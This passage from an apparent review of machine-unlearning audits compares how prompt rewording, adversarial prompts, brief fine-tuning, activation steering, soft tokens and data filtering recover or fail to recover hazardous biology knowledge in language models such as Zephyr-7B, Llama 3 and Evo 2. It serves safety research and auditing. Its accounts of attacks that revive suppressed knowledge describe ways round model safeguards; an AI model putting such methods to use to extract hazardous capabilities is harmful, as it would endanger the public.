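Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed or replaced the technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Most of these changes made little difference to most methods, but ELM was the exception. When the irrelevant text was in Hindi, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored 57.3%, up from about 30% and not far below the original model's 66.5%. An auditor who tried only the other changes would have missed most of what that model could still do.

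They also compared the models' written answers with the letter probabilities that Li and colleagues had used, and the two usually gave similar scores. This suggests that the models were not working out the right letter and then refusing to write it. But a model may hold knowledge that does not show up in the letter probabilities, as the ELM model did until the team added the Hindi text. Four of the methods that resisted every rewording also lowered the models' general knowledge, so some of their resistance may have come from that damage.

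Switching between multiple-choice and open questions can reverse a result. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut one model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%. The same model's score on the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. It had learned to refuse the requests but kept the facts, so someone with a few possible answers to a problem could still use it to choose between them.

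Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether translated questions could draw out unlearned knowledge. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 200, used four methods to make it unlearn two of them, and asked the 40 questions about those two in seven other languages. Only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

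This result is hard to interpret because the team did not report how the original model did on the translated questions. Those scores would have been a positive control, a check that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. A small model may answer poorly in Hindi whether or not it has unlearned anything. The team also scored replies by counting words shared with the correct answer, so a correct reply in a different script from the answer key could have scored zero.

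### Scores under attack

Diamant and colleagues also put adversarial prompts in front of the WMDP questions. They used three kinds of attack and recorded the highest score among them. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B. The last column covers 100 harmless questions on closely related topics, without the worked examples.

| Version of the model | Plain questions | Highest score under attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless related questions |
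|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | not reported | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

All five methods look fairly similar on plain questions. Under attack, models treated with SimNPO and OrthoGrad recover most of their original score, while the RMU model's score hardly changes. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge much more robustly than the others. But the RMU version of Llama lost 20 points on general knowledge and scored close to chance on the harmless questions. On cybersecurity, its MMLU score fell to 23.0%, so it could no longer handle four-option questions on any subject. Resistance to attack is weak evidence of unlearning in a model that has lost this much general ability.

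The RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which Li's team had released, is a more convincing example of unlearning. It scored 31.7% on plain biology questions and 36.4% under attack, and lost only about one point on MMLU. But its score on the harmless related questions fell from 98% to 47%.

Gupta and colleagues found a larger gap between plain questions and attacks. Their four methods did well on Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten authors matches that of a model trained only on the other authors. Three scored above 0.9, where 1 is best. Then a second language model rewrote the questions, for example as role play or a request from someone in authority, and kept trying when an attempt failed. These attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time against the unlearned models, compared with 87.5% against the original model.

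The paper doesn't test how well the attack would work on a reference model that had never seen the two authors. It compares the unlearned model only with the original, which makes the unlearning look almost worthless. In the paper's showcase example, the attack gets a model to output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. A reference model would have been easy to include, because the Forget Quality measure already relies on one.

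The scoring was also generous. An automated judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but wrong answer that the judge counted as a leak.

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the same set of authors but a stricter judge, which did not count even replies rated about 0.8 as leaks. Plain questions drew leaks from a SimNPO model 2% of the time, and their automated search for better prompts raised this to 60%. The model was smaller and had to forget more authors, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Gupta's team, but they suggest that a good deal of information survived unlearning, even by a strict standard.

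Their results on WMDP are less convincing. On 100 biology questions, Llama models unlearned with six methods scored between 21% and 32%. After the search, the scores ranged from 31% to 93%. But the search could try more than 4,000 prompts for each question, and one success was enough. A model that guessed at random each time would have a 94% chance of choosing the right letter at least once in ten tries. The attacking model also had access to the right answer and to information about which wrong options the target tended to choose. Without the same search on a reference model, the 93% cannot show how much knowledge the model had kept.

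### When the test supplies the answer

An attacking model that can answer the question may reveal the answer in its prompt. Diamant and colleagues dropped an attack in which a second language model wrote an introduction to each question, because some introductions contained the answer. One introduction included the fact that a certain substance is not in a common vaccine, and the question was which of four substances the vaccine does not contain. The team found a way to catch such direct statements of the answer but kept missing subtler hints.

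A prompt can also carry information that no reader would notice, which is why Feng and colleagues doubted the optimised 100-token prompt that seemed to recover unlearned biology. They estimated that encoding the answers would take 1,430 bits, but fewer would be enough because the model would get some answers right by guessing. A prompt that supplied 40% of the answers and left the model to guess the rest would need only about 1,040 bits to produce the same score.

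The attackers optimised the prompt on a few questions whose answers contain less than 20 bits in total. But their method also steered the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which answered most questions correctly, so other information could in principle have entered the prompt that way.

In Feng's control, a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test also helped an ordinary model. The ordinary model had never gone through unlearning, so the gain cannot have come from undoing it. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised wrong answers could show whether the prompt carried answers. If the new prompt raised the ordinary model's score by just as much, it would be helping in some general way.

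Feng and colleagues also found that the gain depended on how the model had to answer. With the optimised prompt, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Someone planning an attack would usually need the written answer. The 26.3% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because guessing an answer in words is much harder than picking one of four letters.

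They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information an attack can put into a model, and that they publish results for several question formats side by side. Two further controls would answer most of the objection:

- The auditor can write new questions after fixing the prompt, on facts that nobody used in the search for it. A prompt cannot easily contain answers to questions that did not exist when someone made it.
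- The auditor can give the same prompt to a reference model. Suppose a prompt raises an unlearned model from 25% to 55%. If it also raises the reference model from 30% to 54%, the attack has shown very little. If the reference model stays at 30%, the unlearned model had almost certainly kept some knowledge.

For large models, the second control usually requires a stand-in model, partly because, as Qiu and colleagues note, outside auditors cannot access the companies' training data. A stand-in may respond differently to a prompt optimised for another model.

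### Correct answers that the model was allowed to keep

A correct answer doesn't always mean that unlearning failed, because the fact may also appear in the retain set. The festival programme that mentioned the Varnholt bell was an imaginary case, but Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, found that such overlap is common in MUSE, a widely used unlearning benchmark based on news articles and books. They used a program to turn the text into simple facts, each linking two things, such as Harry Potter attending Hogwarts. About a third of the facts in the forget set also appeared in the retain set.

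The team then generated questions from the news facts and put them to four unlearned models. Leaving out the shared facts cut the number of apparent failures by 71% to 73% when the team looked for the exact words of the answer, and by 58% to 59% when it accepted answers with the same meaning. Part of that drop came from asking fewer questions, since the test shrank from about 126,000 questions to 70,000. But the failure rate by exact wording also fell, from 10–14% of questions to 5–7%.

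These figures are approximate. People checked a sample and found that the program had extracted only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts correctly. It also recognised overlap only when two facts matched exactly, so it would have missed some facts that the retain set worded differently.

For a copyright or privacy request, an auditor should remove the shared facts before scoring. For dangerous knowledge, the auditor should report them separately, because the model still has them.

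### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge, as Li and colleagues found in their first experiments. Their model kept most of its college biology, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. The overall MMLU score did not show the loss because few of its questions cover those subjects.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such gaps directly. They took keywords from the documents used for unlearning, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and removed any question whose answer was in the documents. Before unlearning, none of Zephyr-7B's replies received the lowest quality score. After RMU, 45.7% did, although the model's MMLU score fell by only about one point. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer even to a question about how virology relates to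 medicine and biochemistry.

The team then trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The answers to 98.7% of these questions got the lowest score, which shows that the damage reached well beyond what the standard tests detected. The figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because the search kept only questions that had failed.

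Such damage tends to be worst on knowledge close to the target. In an experiment with a different unlearning method, *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the most closely related knowledge and by 3.6 and 2.9 points on less closely related knowledge.

Knowledge holes harm users, but checking for them also helps an auditor interpret a low score. A model that had never seen the hazardous documents should still do well on ordinary virology. If an unlearned model fails the hazardous questions but passes closely related harmless ones, missing knowledge is a reasonable explanation. If it fails both, the score may reflect general damage to its ability to answer questions in that field. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes this comparison by testing forgotten material, closely related material and general material separately. It also warns that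 a model's behaviour alone may not be enough to show that unlearning worked.

### How much a set of questions covers

MUSE tests unlearning on each of its collections with 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues estimated that these questions cover at most 7.1% of the facts in the books to be forgotten and 0.8% of the facts in the news articles (193 out of 24,763). Suppose unlearning had left 50 of those news facts intact. A test of 193 facts chosen at random would miss all 50 about two times out of three, and the auditor would see a perfect result.

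WMDP has more questions but the same limitation, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that could help someone build a weapon. If a model does badly on the hazardous questions, does well on the accompanying harmless ones, and matches a reference model with and without adversarial prompts, the auditor has good evidence about its behaviour on those questions under those prompts. The result does not extend to facts that nobody asked about or to fine-tuned copies of the model.

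## Tests that change or inspect the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can, besides prompting it, train it a little further or examine its activations as it processes text. Both approaches have uncovered knowledge that earlier prompt tests missed, and both have produced false alarms.

### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, the auditor briefly fine-tunes the model and then asks again about the supposedly removed knowledge. The result depends on what the training text contains. Suppose the auditor fine-tunes a model on a few pages about bells in other towns, and the model then says the Varnholt bell is called Odile. The training text did not contain that name, so unless the model made a lucky guess, the name was already in the weights.

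Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They fine-tuned a version of Zephyr-7B that Li's team had unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations for hazardous text. Unlearning had lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set raised the score to 62.4%. Fine-tuning instead on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised it to 61.6%. Feng and colleagues later described the five samples as coming from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues report that they came from the forget set.

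A rise from 29.9% to 62.4% means about 410 more correct answers. Five samples are very unlikely to contain that many answers, and ten samples of ordinary biology should contain hardly any, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

NPO was somewhat more resistant, reaching 52.7% after training on the ten retain-set samples. A third model, which the team had trained only to refuse hazardous questions, reached 57.0%. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully. The team concluded that unlearning mostly obscured knowledge, much as ordinary refusal training does.

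### Training on some facts and testing on others

Knowledge of general biology could still help a model somewhat with hazardous biology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids this problem.

They define information as removed when the weights give no clue to the answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model had truly lost that date, its weights would have been the same had the organization dated from 1949, apart from the usual randomness of training. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

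Nobody can change the past to check this, so they estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Use an unlearning method on all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
5. Test it on the fifth group, which the fine-tuning left out.

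If unlearning taught the model a general habit of withholding these facts, training it on four of the groups should break the habit for the fifth too. The training cannot teach the fifth group directly, because the facts are independent. If the model then gets more of the fifth group right than it would by guessing, the extra facts were probably in its weights all along.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU; gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well; and training the model on wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%. The facts they used included historical dates, academic questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible.

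In all these cases, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio overstates how many facts the model recovered, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would score about 25%, a ratio of 36%. An unlearned model with a ratio of 88% would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score and still a poor result for unlearning.

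To check that the test was not teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays, retrained it on four of the five groups, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The excess may come from picking the best of several runs.

As a positive control, they also taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which ensured that the birthdays stayed in the weights. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test could find hidden knowledge.

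When Deeb and Roger used the three methods on the birthdays in the ordinary way, RMU again failed to remove most of the information. For the other two methods, the recovery ratio was below 35%, not far from what guessing would produce, so these two may have removed most of the birthdays. But the model had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial than what a model learns in its main training. If so, tests on invented facts may make unlearning look better than it would on hazardous biology, which a model usually learns in its main training.

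The design does not suit every kind of knowledge. A skill such as programming does not divide into independent facts, and a model may be able to infer some steps of a dangerous procedure from the others. The test could also miss facts if unlearning had hidden each one in a different part of the model, because exposing some would not expose the rest. A developer might also hide knowledge in a way that no practical test would find.

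### Fine-tuning as a guide to future prompt attacks

A company that keeps its weights private may mainly want to know whether a new prompt could bring the knowledge out. Fine-tuning tests can help answer that too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning tests with prompt attacks on 65 models, all based on Llama 3 8B.

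Sixty-four of the 65 models came from using eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge, with eight versions saved for each method. The developers of one method, TAR, had released the 65th. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Another method, RepNoise, also aims to resist fine-tuning, and it pushes the model's activations for harmful text towards random noise.

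The team tried five attacks that changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. Each attack used the same change for every question, which made it harder to supply answers to individual questions. The table gives the WMDP biology scores for the best model version from each method, and a score out of 10 for its conversation quality.

| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
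|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

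Prompt attacks raised the unlearned models' scores by at most 14 points, and usually by much less. Tampering raised the score of the model unlearned with representation rerouting to 66%. An auditor who used only prompt attacks might have wrongly concluded that this method had removed the knowledge. Only the TAR model resisted tampering, but it could barely hold a conversation.

For six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 samples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points. Other attacks took more steps. The paper's summary says its fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes attacks with 50 steps and 400 examples.

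On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So if brief fine-tuning fails to revive the knowledge, a new prompt will probably fail too. This isn't guaranteed, because the secret attack beat fine-tuning on five models, and the 65 are closely related, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

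Tampering attacks were less useful for predicting exactly how well a prompt attack would work. Che and colleagues added tampering results to a prediction based on other prompt attacks, which raised its correlation with the worst-case result from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions largely failed on a different biology test from the Institute. Once the general link between scores on the two tests was accounted for, the results of most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict how the models would do on the other test.

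### Methods built to resist relearning

Newer unlearning methods often do better, at least against the attacks their developers try. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence to NPO. After three passes through a sample of the forget set, an ordinary NPO model's score on hazardous biology rose from about 26% to 51%, while the defended model stayed at 26%. With 60 training samples, the defended model reached 36%. The defence is a clear improvement, but anyone who has downloaded the weights could easily train on more than 60 samples.

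*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test to compare models with and without a new defence, choosing pairs that had almost the same score before the attack. The defended models recovered less. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also reports lower recovery with its method after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, although recovery still rose as the attacker used more of the target data.

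An attack's success depends heavily on the settings the attacker chooses. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods at different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. With enough learning rates to choose from, the attack succeeded against every method. When Deeb and Roger ran a similarly wide search against RepNoise, they too recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

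However, the 2026 result may partly reflect new learning. The attackers trained on 1,020 WMDP questions and tested on another 255, and Deeb and Roger had found that some WMDP questions rely on the same information. The attackers also let training continue until accuracy passed 60%. The original model had scored 51% on those 255 questions, so any run that passed 60% had gained more accuracy than unlearning had removed.

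*Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a 3-billion-weight Llama model until it got none of the forgotten facts right. Retraining the model on a tenth of those facts then raised its accuracy on the rest from zero to over 60% in the worst case.

Models that handle images have similar weaknesses. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model forget the faces of three celebrities, and concluded that many methods hide such knowledge instead of removing it. In one attack, they retrained the model on data like the forget set, with answers from the original model. This may have taught it the names again, so their attack with a different set of data is better evidence.

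### When the test supplies the knowledge

Even training on apparently unrelated facts can produce a false positive. Feng and colleagues showed this with TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned anything about the authors. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the set, its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly.

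Phi-1.5 had nothing to recover, and Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to misleading patterns in the questions. If the right answer is often the most detailed option, for example, a model can learn to choose it without knowing anything about the author. The set also has ten questions on each author. If some of an author's questions were used for training and others for testing, the training questions might have given clues to the test questions.

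If Phi-1.5 had previously learned and then unlearned facts about TOFU's fictional authors, an auditor might have taken the same rise as proof that unlearning had failed. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays largely avoid this problem, but the dates and hazardous-knowledge questions behind their 88% figure are harder to check because Llama 3 had already learned many of those facts, and nobody had an otherwise identical model that hadn't learned them for comparison.

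The format of the training text can also change the result. Feng's team unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with research papers, then retrained each on both formats. Recovery usually took fewer samples when the retraining format matched the one used for unlearning. An auditor who retrains on a different format may therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

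The scoring method also mattered, as it had with the team's optimised prompt. Retraining tended to restore the original accuracy when the team compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but it did not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially for NPO.

An attack on the model's embedding layer can supply even more information. This layer turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers before the rest of the model processes it. Someone with the weights can skip the words and feed in any lists of numbers they like, which researchers call soft tokens. The attacker starts with the text they want the model to produce and adjusts the numbers until it does.

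Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, counted how many soft tokens it took to make Llama 2 give the TOFU answers. It took an average of 3.07 for a model never trained on TOFU, 2.95 for one trained on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had unlearned it. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the attack could not show whether a model knew the answers.

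The team then made a model output random strings of characters, which it could not have learned. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, which contain about 980 bits of information. An ordinary token from Llama 2's vocabulary can carry only about 15 bits.

This does not rule out every attack on the embedding layer. Chen and colleagues made a separate set of soft tokens for each answer, whereas Che's team used 64 questions to find one change and applied it to all the others. It is much harder for a single change to supply the answers to hundreds of questions the attacker did not use to find it. An auditor can check whether it does by applying the same attack to a reference model.

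### Comparing the whole learning curve

An auditor can resolve most of the argument about relearning with the same check, by giving the unlearned model and a reference model the same training and testing both several times along the way. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), if a model has been retrained without the forget set, fine-tuning it on harmless text should ideally not bring back the target knowledge. If the reference model also improves, some of the unlearned model's gain came from the training text or from practice with the test.

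The table shows how this could work. The figures are invented.

| Training documents | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 33% |
| 100 | 62% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 64% |

After ten documents, the unlearned model had gained 31 points and the reference model only 2, so the unlearned model had almost certainly kept a good deal of knowledge. By 1,000 documents, the training had taught the reference model nearly as much. An auditor who compared the two models only at that point would see almost no difference and might conclude that unlearning had worked. Without the reference model, an auditor would see the unlearned model's score rise from 27% to 65% and might credit all of that to hidden knowledge.

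A successfully unlearned model should follow the reference curve, whether that curve starts high or low. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), image classifiers retrained without the forget set often still scored fairly high on it.

A model that learns more slowly than the reference is also suspicious, because a developer can make relearning slow without removing any knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to delay relearning. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height represents the model's error. A developer can slow this by making the surface very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, since a step small enough not to overshoot in the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones. The auditor should therefore try a range of learning rates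 on both models and compare the best learning curve for each.

The auditor should also track general ability. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, one method damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that it scored only 26.3% on general questions. Relearning raised its score on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but it also raised the general score to 54.5%, so the training had partly restored the model's general ability. This case was an exception in the study. In general, the methods that looked most successful before the relearning attack were the ones whose results worsened the most after it.

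For a large model, the main difficulty is still finding a suitable reference. *FIT to Forget* (2026) creates a stand-in by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic examples that it did not already know. One copy is trained on all the examples, and the other, which serves as the reference, is trained only on those to be retained. This allows a controlled comparison, but the model learns the examples through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that some methods remove such knowledge more easily than knowledge from pretraining.

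### Looking inside without training

The auditor can avoid teaching the model anything by studying its activations without changing its weights. One technique, the logit lens, converts the activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer. It may reveal an answer that later layers suppress.

Łucki's team tried this on the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy at the best layer was 66.2% in the original Zephyr-7B but 31.8% in the RMU model, which seemed to suggest that the knowledge was gone.

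Another test on the RMU model showed that unlearning had not removed its hazardous knowledge. The team gave hazardous text to the original and unlearned models and calculated the average difference between their activations in each layer, which they treated as the direction in which unlearning had pushed the activations. Then, while the unlearned model answered questions, they removed the part of its activations along that direction. Its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, without any change to its weights. The same procedure raised the NPO model's score only to 45.1%. It probably works so well on RMU because RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text in one direction.

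The team also found a set of weights, 0.9% of the total, that seemed to suppress the knowledge. Deleting them raised the RMU model's score to 54.0%.

Unlearning and ordinary refusal can work separately, although Łucki's team called the directions they removed "refusal directions." In a Llama 3 model unlearned with a variant of RMU, removing the direction behind its refusals cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not improve the model's score on hazardous biology. A test that only switches off refusals can therefore miss knowledge that unlearning has hidden in another way.

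The logit lens missed the knowledge because it reads activations, while a fact may be stored in weights that the model has not yet used. After RMU, the name Odile might appear nowhere in the activations, even though the weights still hold it. Deeb and Roger make the same point about linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Probes do badly on RMU models, but other attacks still get answers out of those models.

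Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes to measure how much information remains after unlearning. They train one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's. Both probes are trained to predict whether a passage belongs to the forget set and to give the same answers as each other. The more accurate their matching answers are, the more information the two models share about which passages were in the forget set. The researchers call this shared information residual knowledge. With equal numbers of passages inside and outside the forget set, it can be at most one bit.

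On TOFU, a Llama model still had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after unlearning that simply trained it to predict the forget set badly. NPO left 0.26 bits and RMU left 0.08. A reference model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits, so the measure was close to zero when the knowledge was absent. Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be easier to attack. For Llama, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.41 for an existing test of whether a text was in the training data.

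But the probes only detect whether a passage was in the forget set, not whether the model can answer questions about it. RMU did best in this audit, and gradient difference did much worse, at 0.32 bits. In Deeb and Roger's test on invented birthdays, however, retraining recovered most of the information after RMU and little after gradient difference. The two studies used different facts, but an auditor cannot rely on the probe score alone. Goel and colleagues' method also gives only a minimum for the shared information. A high score is therefore good evidence that some information remains, but more may remain than a low score indicates, although they suggest that a score near zero might serve as a certificate of removal.

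A probe may also read information that the model itself cannot use. A probe is a small, separately trained model, and it can combine activations in ways that the later layers never do. It might classify a passage about Varnholt as part of the forget set even if the model could not produce the name Odile. An auditor can test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change.

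Other researchers compare the original weights with the unlearned ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) explains why a large difference doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning removed a lot of knowledge. The changes may have mainly damaged weights that the model needs for other subjects, while a small change in the right place may resist relearning well. The paper's measure checks whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set. An auditor could use it to predict how relearning tests will turn out and decide which models to test first.

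## Evidence from what the model was trained on

Training records are evidence of what went into a model, whereas prompts, fine-tuning and probes test the finished model. If a developer can show that the training text contained nothing about the bell of Varnholt, an auditor has good reason to expect that the model does not know the name Odile, even without trying every possible attack. But a list of training documents does not prove that the model lacks this knowledge, because the model could have acquired it in ways the list does not cover.

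Filtering also produces a model trained without the target documents, a reference that most unlearning studies lack. If the developer trains another model in the same way on the unfiltered text, any difference between the two beyond random variation in training is due to the removed documents.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered text and others of the same design on text they had filtered to try to remove the kind of biology that the WMDP questions test. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with 50 billion tokens that included more specialist, high-quality material.

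The filter first checked each training document against a list of keywords, which a language model had drawn up from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these keywords to be flagged and went straight into the training text. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. The classifier would let through, for example, a leaflet that told people to cover their coughs to stop pathogens spreading. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

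A strong version of the filter deleted every document with two or more keywords, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there, so the classifier let through nearly half of the documents flagged by keywords.

The team trained the unfiltered model only until it got about 50% of the WMDP biology questions right. The filtered models did worse on multiple-choice questions and scored at chance in a format that did not show the options side by side. They showed no loss of general knowledge outside biology. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, lowered the multiple-choice scores further, so filtering did not look clearly better than suppression on plain questions.

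### Fine-tuning a filtered model

The models differed when O'Brien's team fine-tuned them on the WMDP documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

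In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and counted how many tokens of biology text each one needed before it could predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained to unlearn biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles needed 92 million. The filtered models show roughly how much text it takes to learn biology from scratch, so the RMU model had evidently kept much of its biology knowledge.

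Resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is less impressive than it sounds, because the computing is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think finding good text to train on may be harder, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly hazardous documents could be even harder to collect.

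The experiment also favoured the filter in one respect. The filter's keywords came from the same documents that the team used for the attack, and the test questions covered the same field. A developer filtering for real threats has no such list of everything the filter needs to catch.

A developer can make relearning slower than in a filtered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) mixed ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed a model to get worse at medical text. Their billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a filtered model did to match an unfiltered one. This may be a useful defence for open models, but like other ways of slowing relearning, it is not evidence that the model knows less, since a filtered model already lacks the documents.

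### What came back in Evo 2

Some of the clearest tests of filtering concern biological models. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute, learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They did not want to release a tool that could help people design dangerous viruses.

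Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on 110 human viruses and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next letter of a sequence. Guessing evenly among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4, and always assigning 100% probability to the correct letter gives 1. The table gives the median perplexities.

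| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 human viruses used for fine-tuning | The 12 human viruses held back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model performed close to chance on human viruses, as its developers had intended. Fine-tuning greatly improved its predictions for the 110 viruses in the training set but barely helped with the other 12, where the fine-tuned model's lead over the control was not statistically significant. The attack had therefore mostly taught the model those 110 viruses rather than uncovering a general knowledge of human viruses that the filter had failed to keep out.

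The same model did slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies, a task it had not trained on. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original model and the control did no better than chance, while a specialised tool scored 80%.

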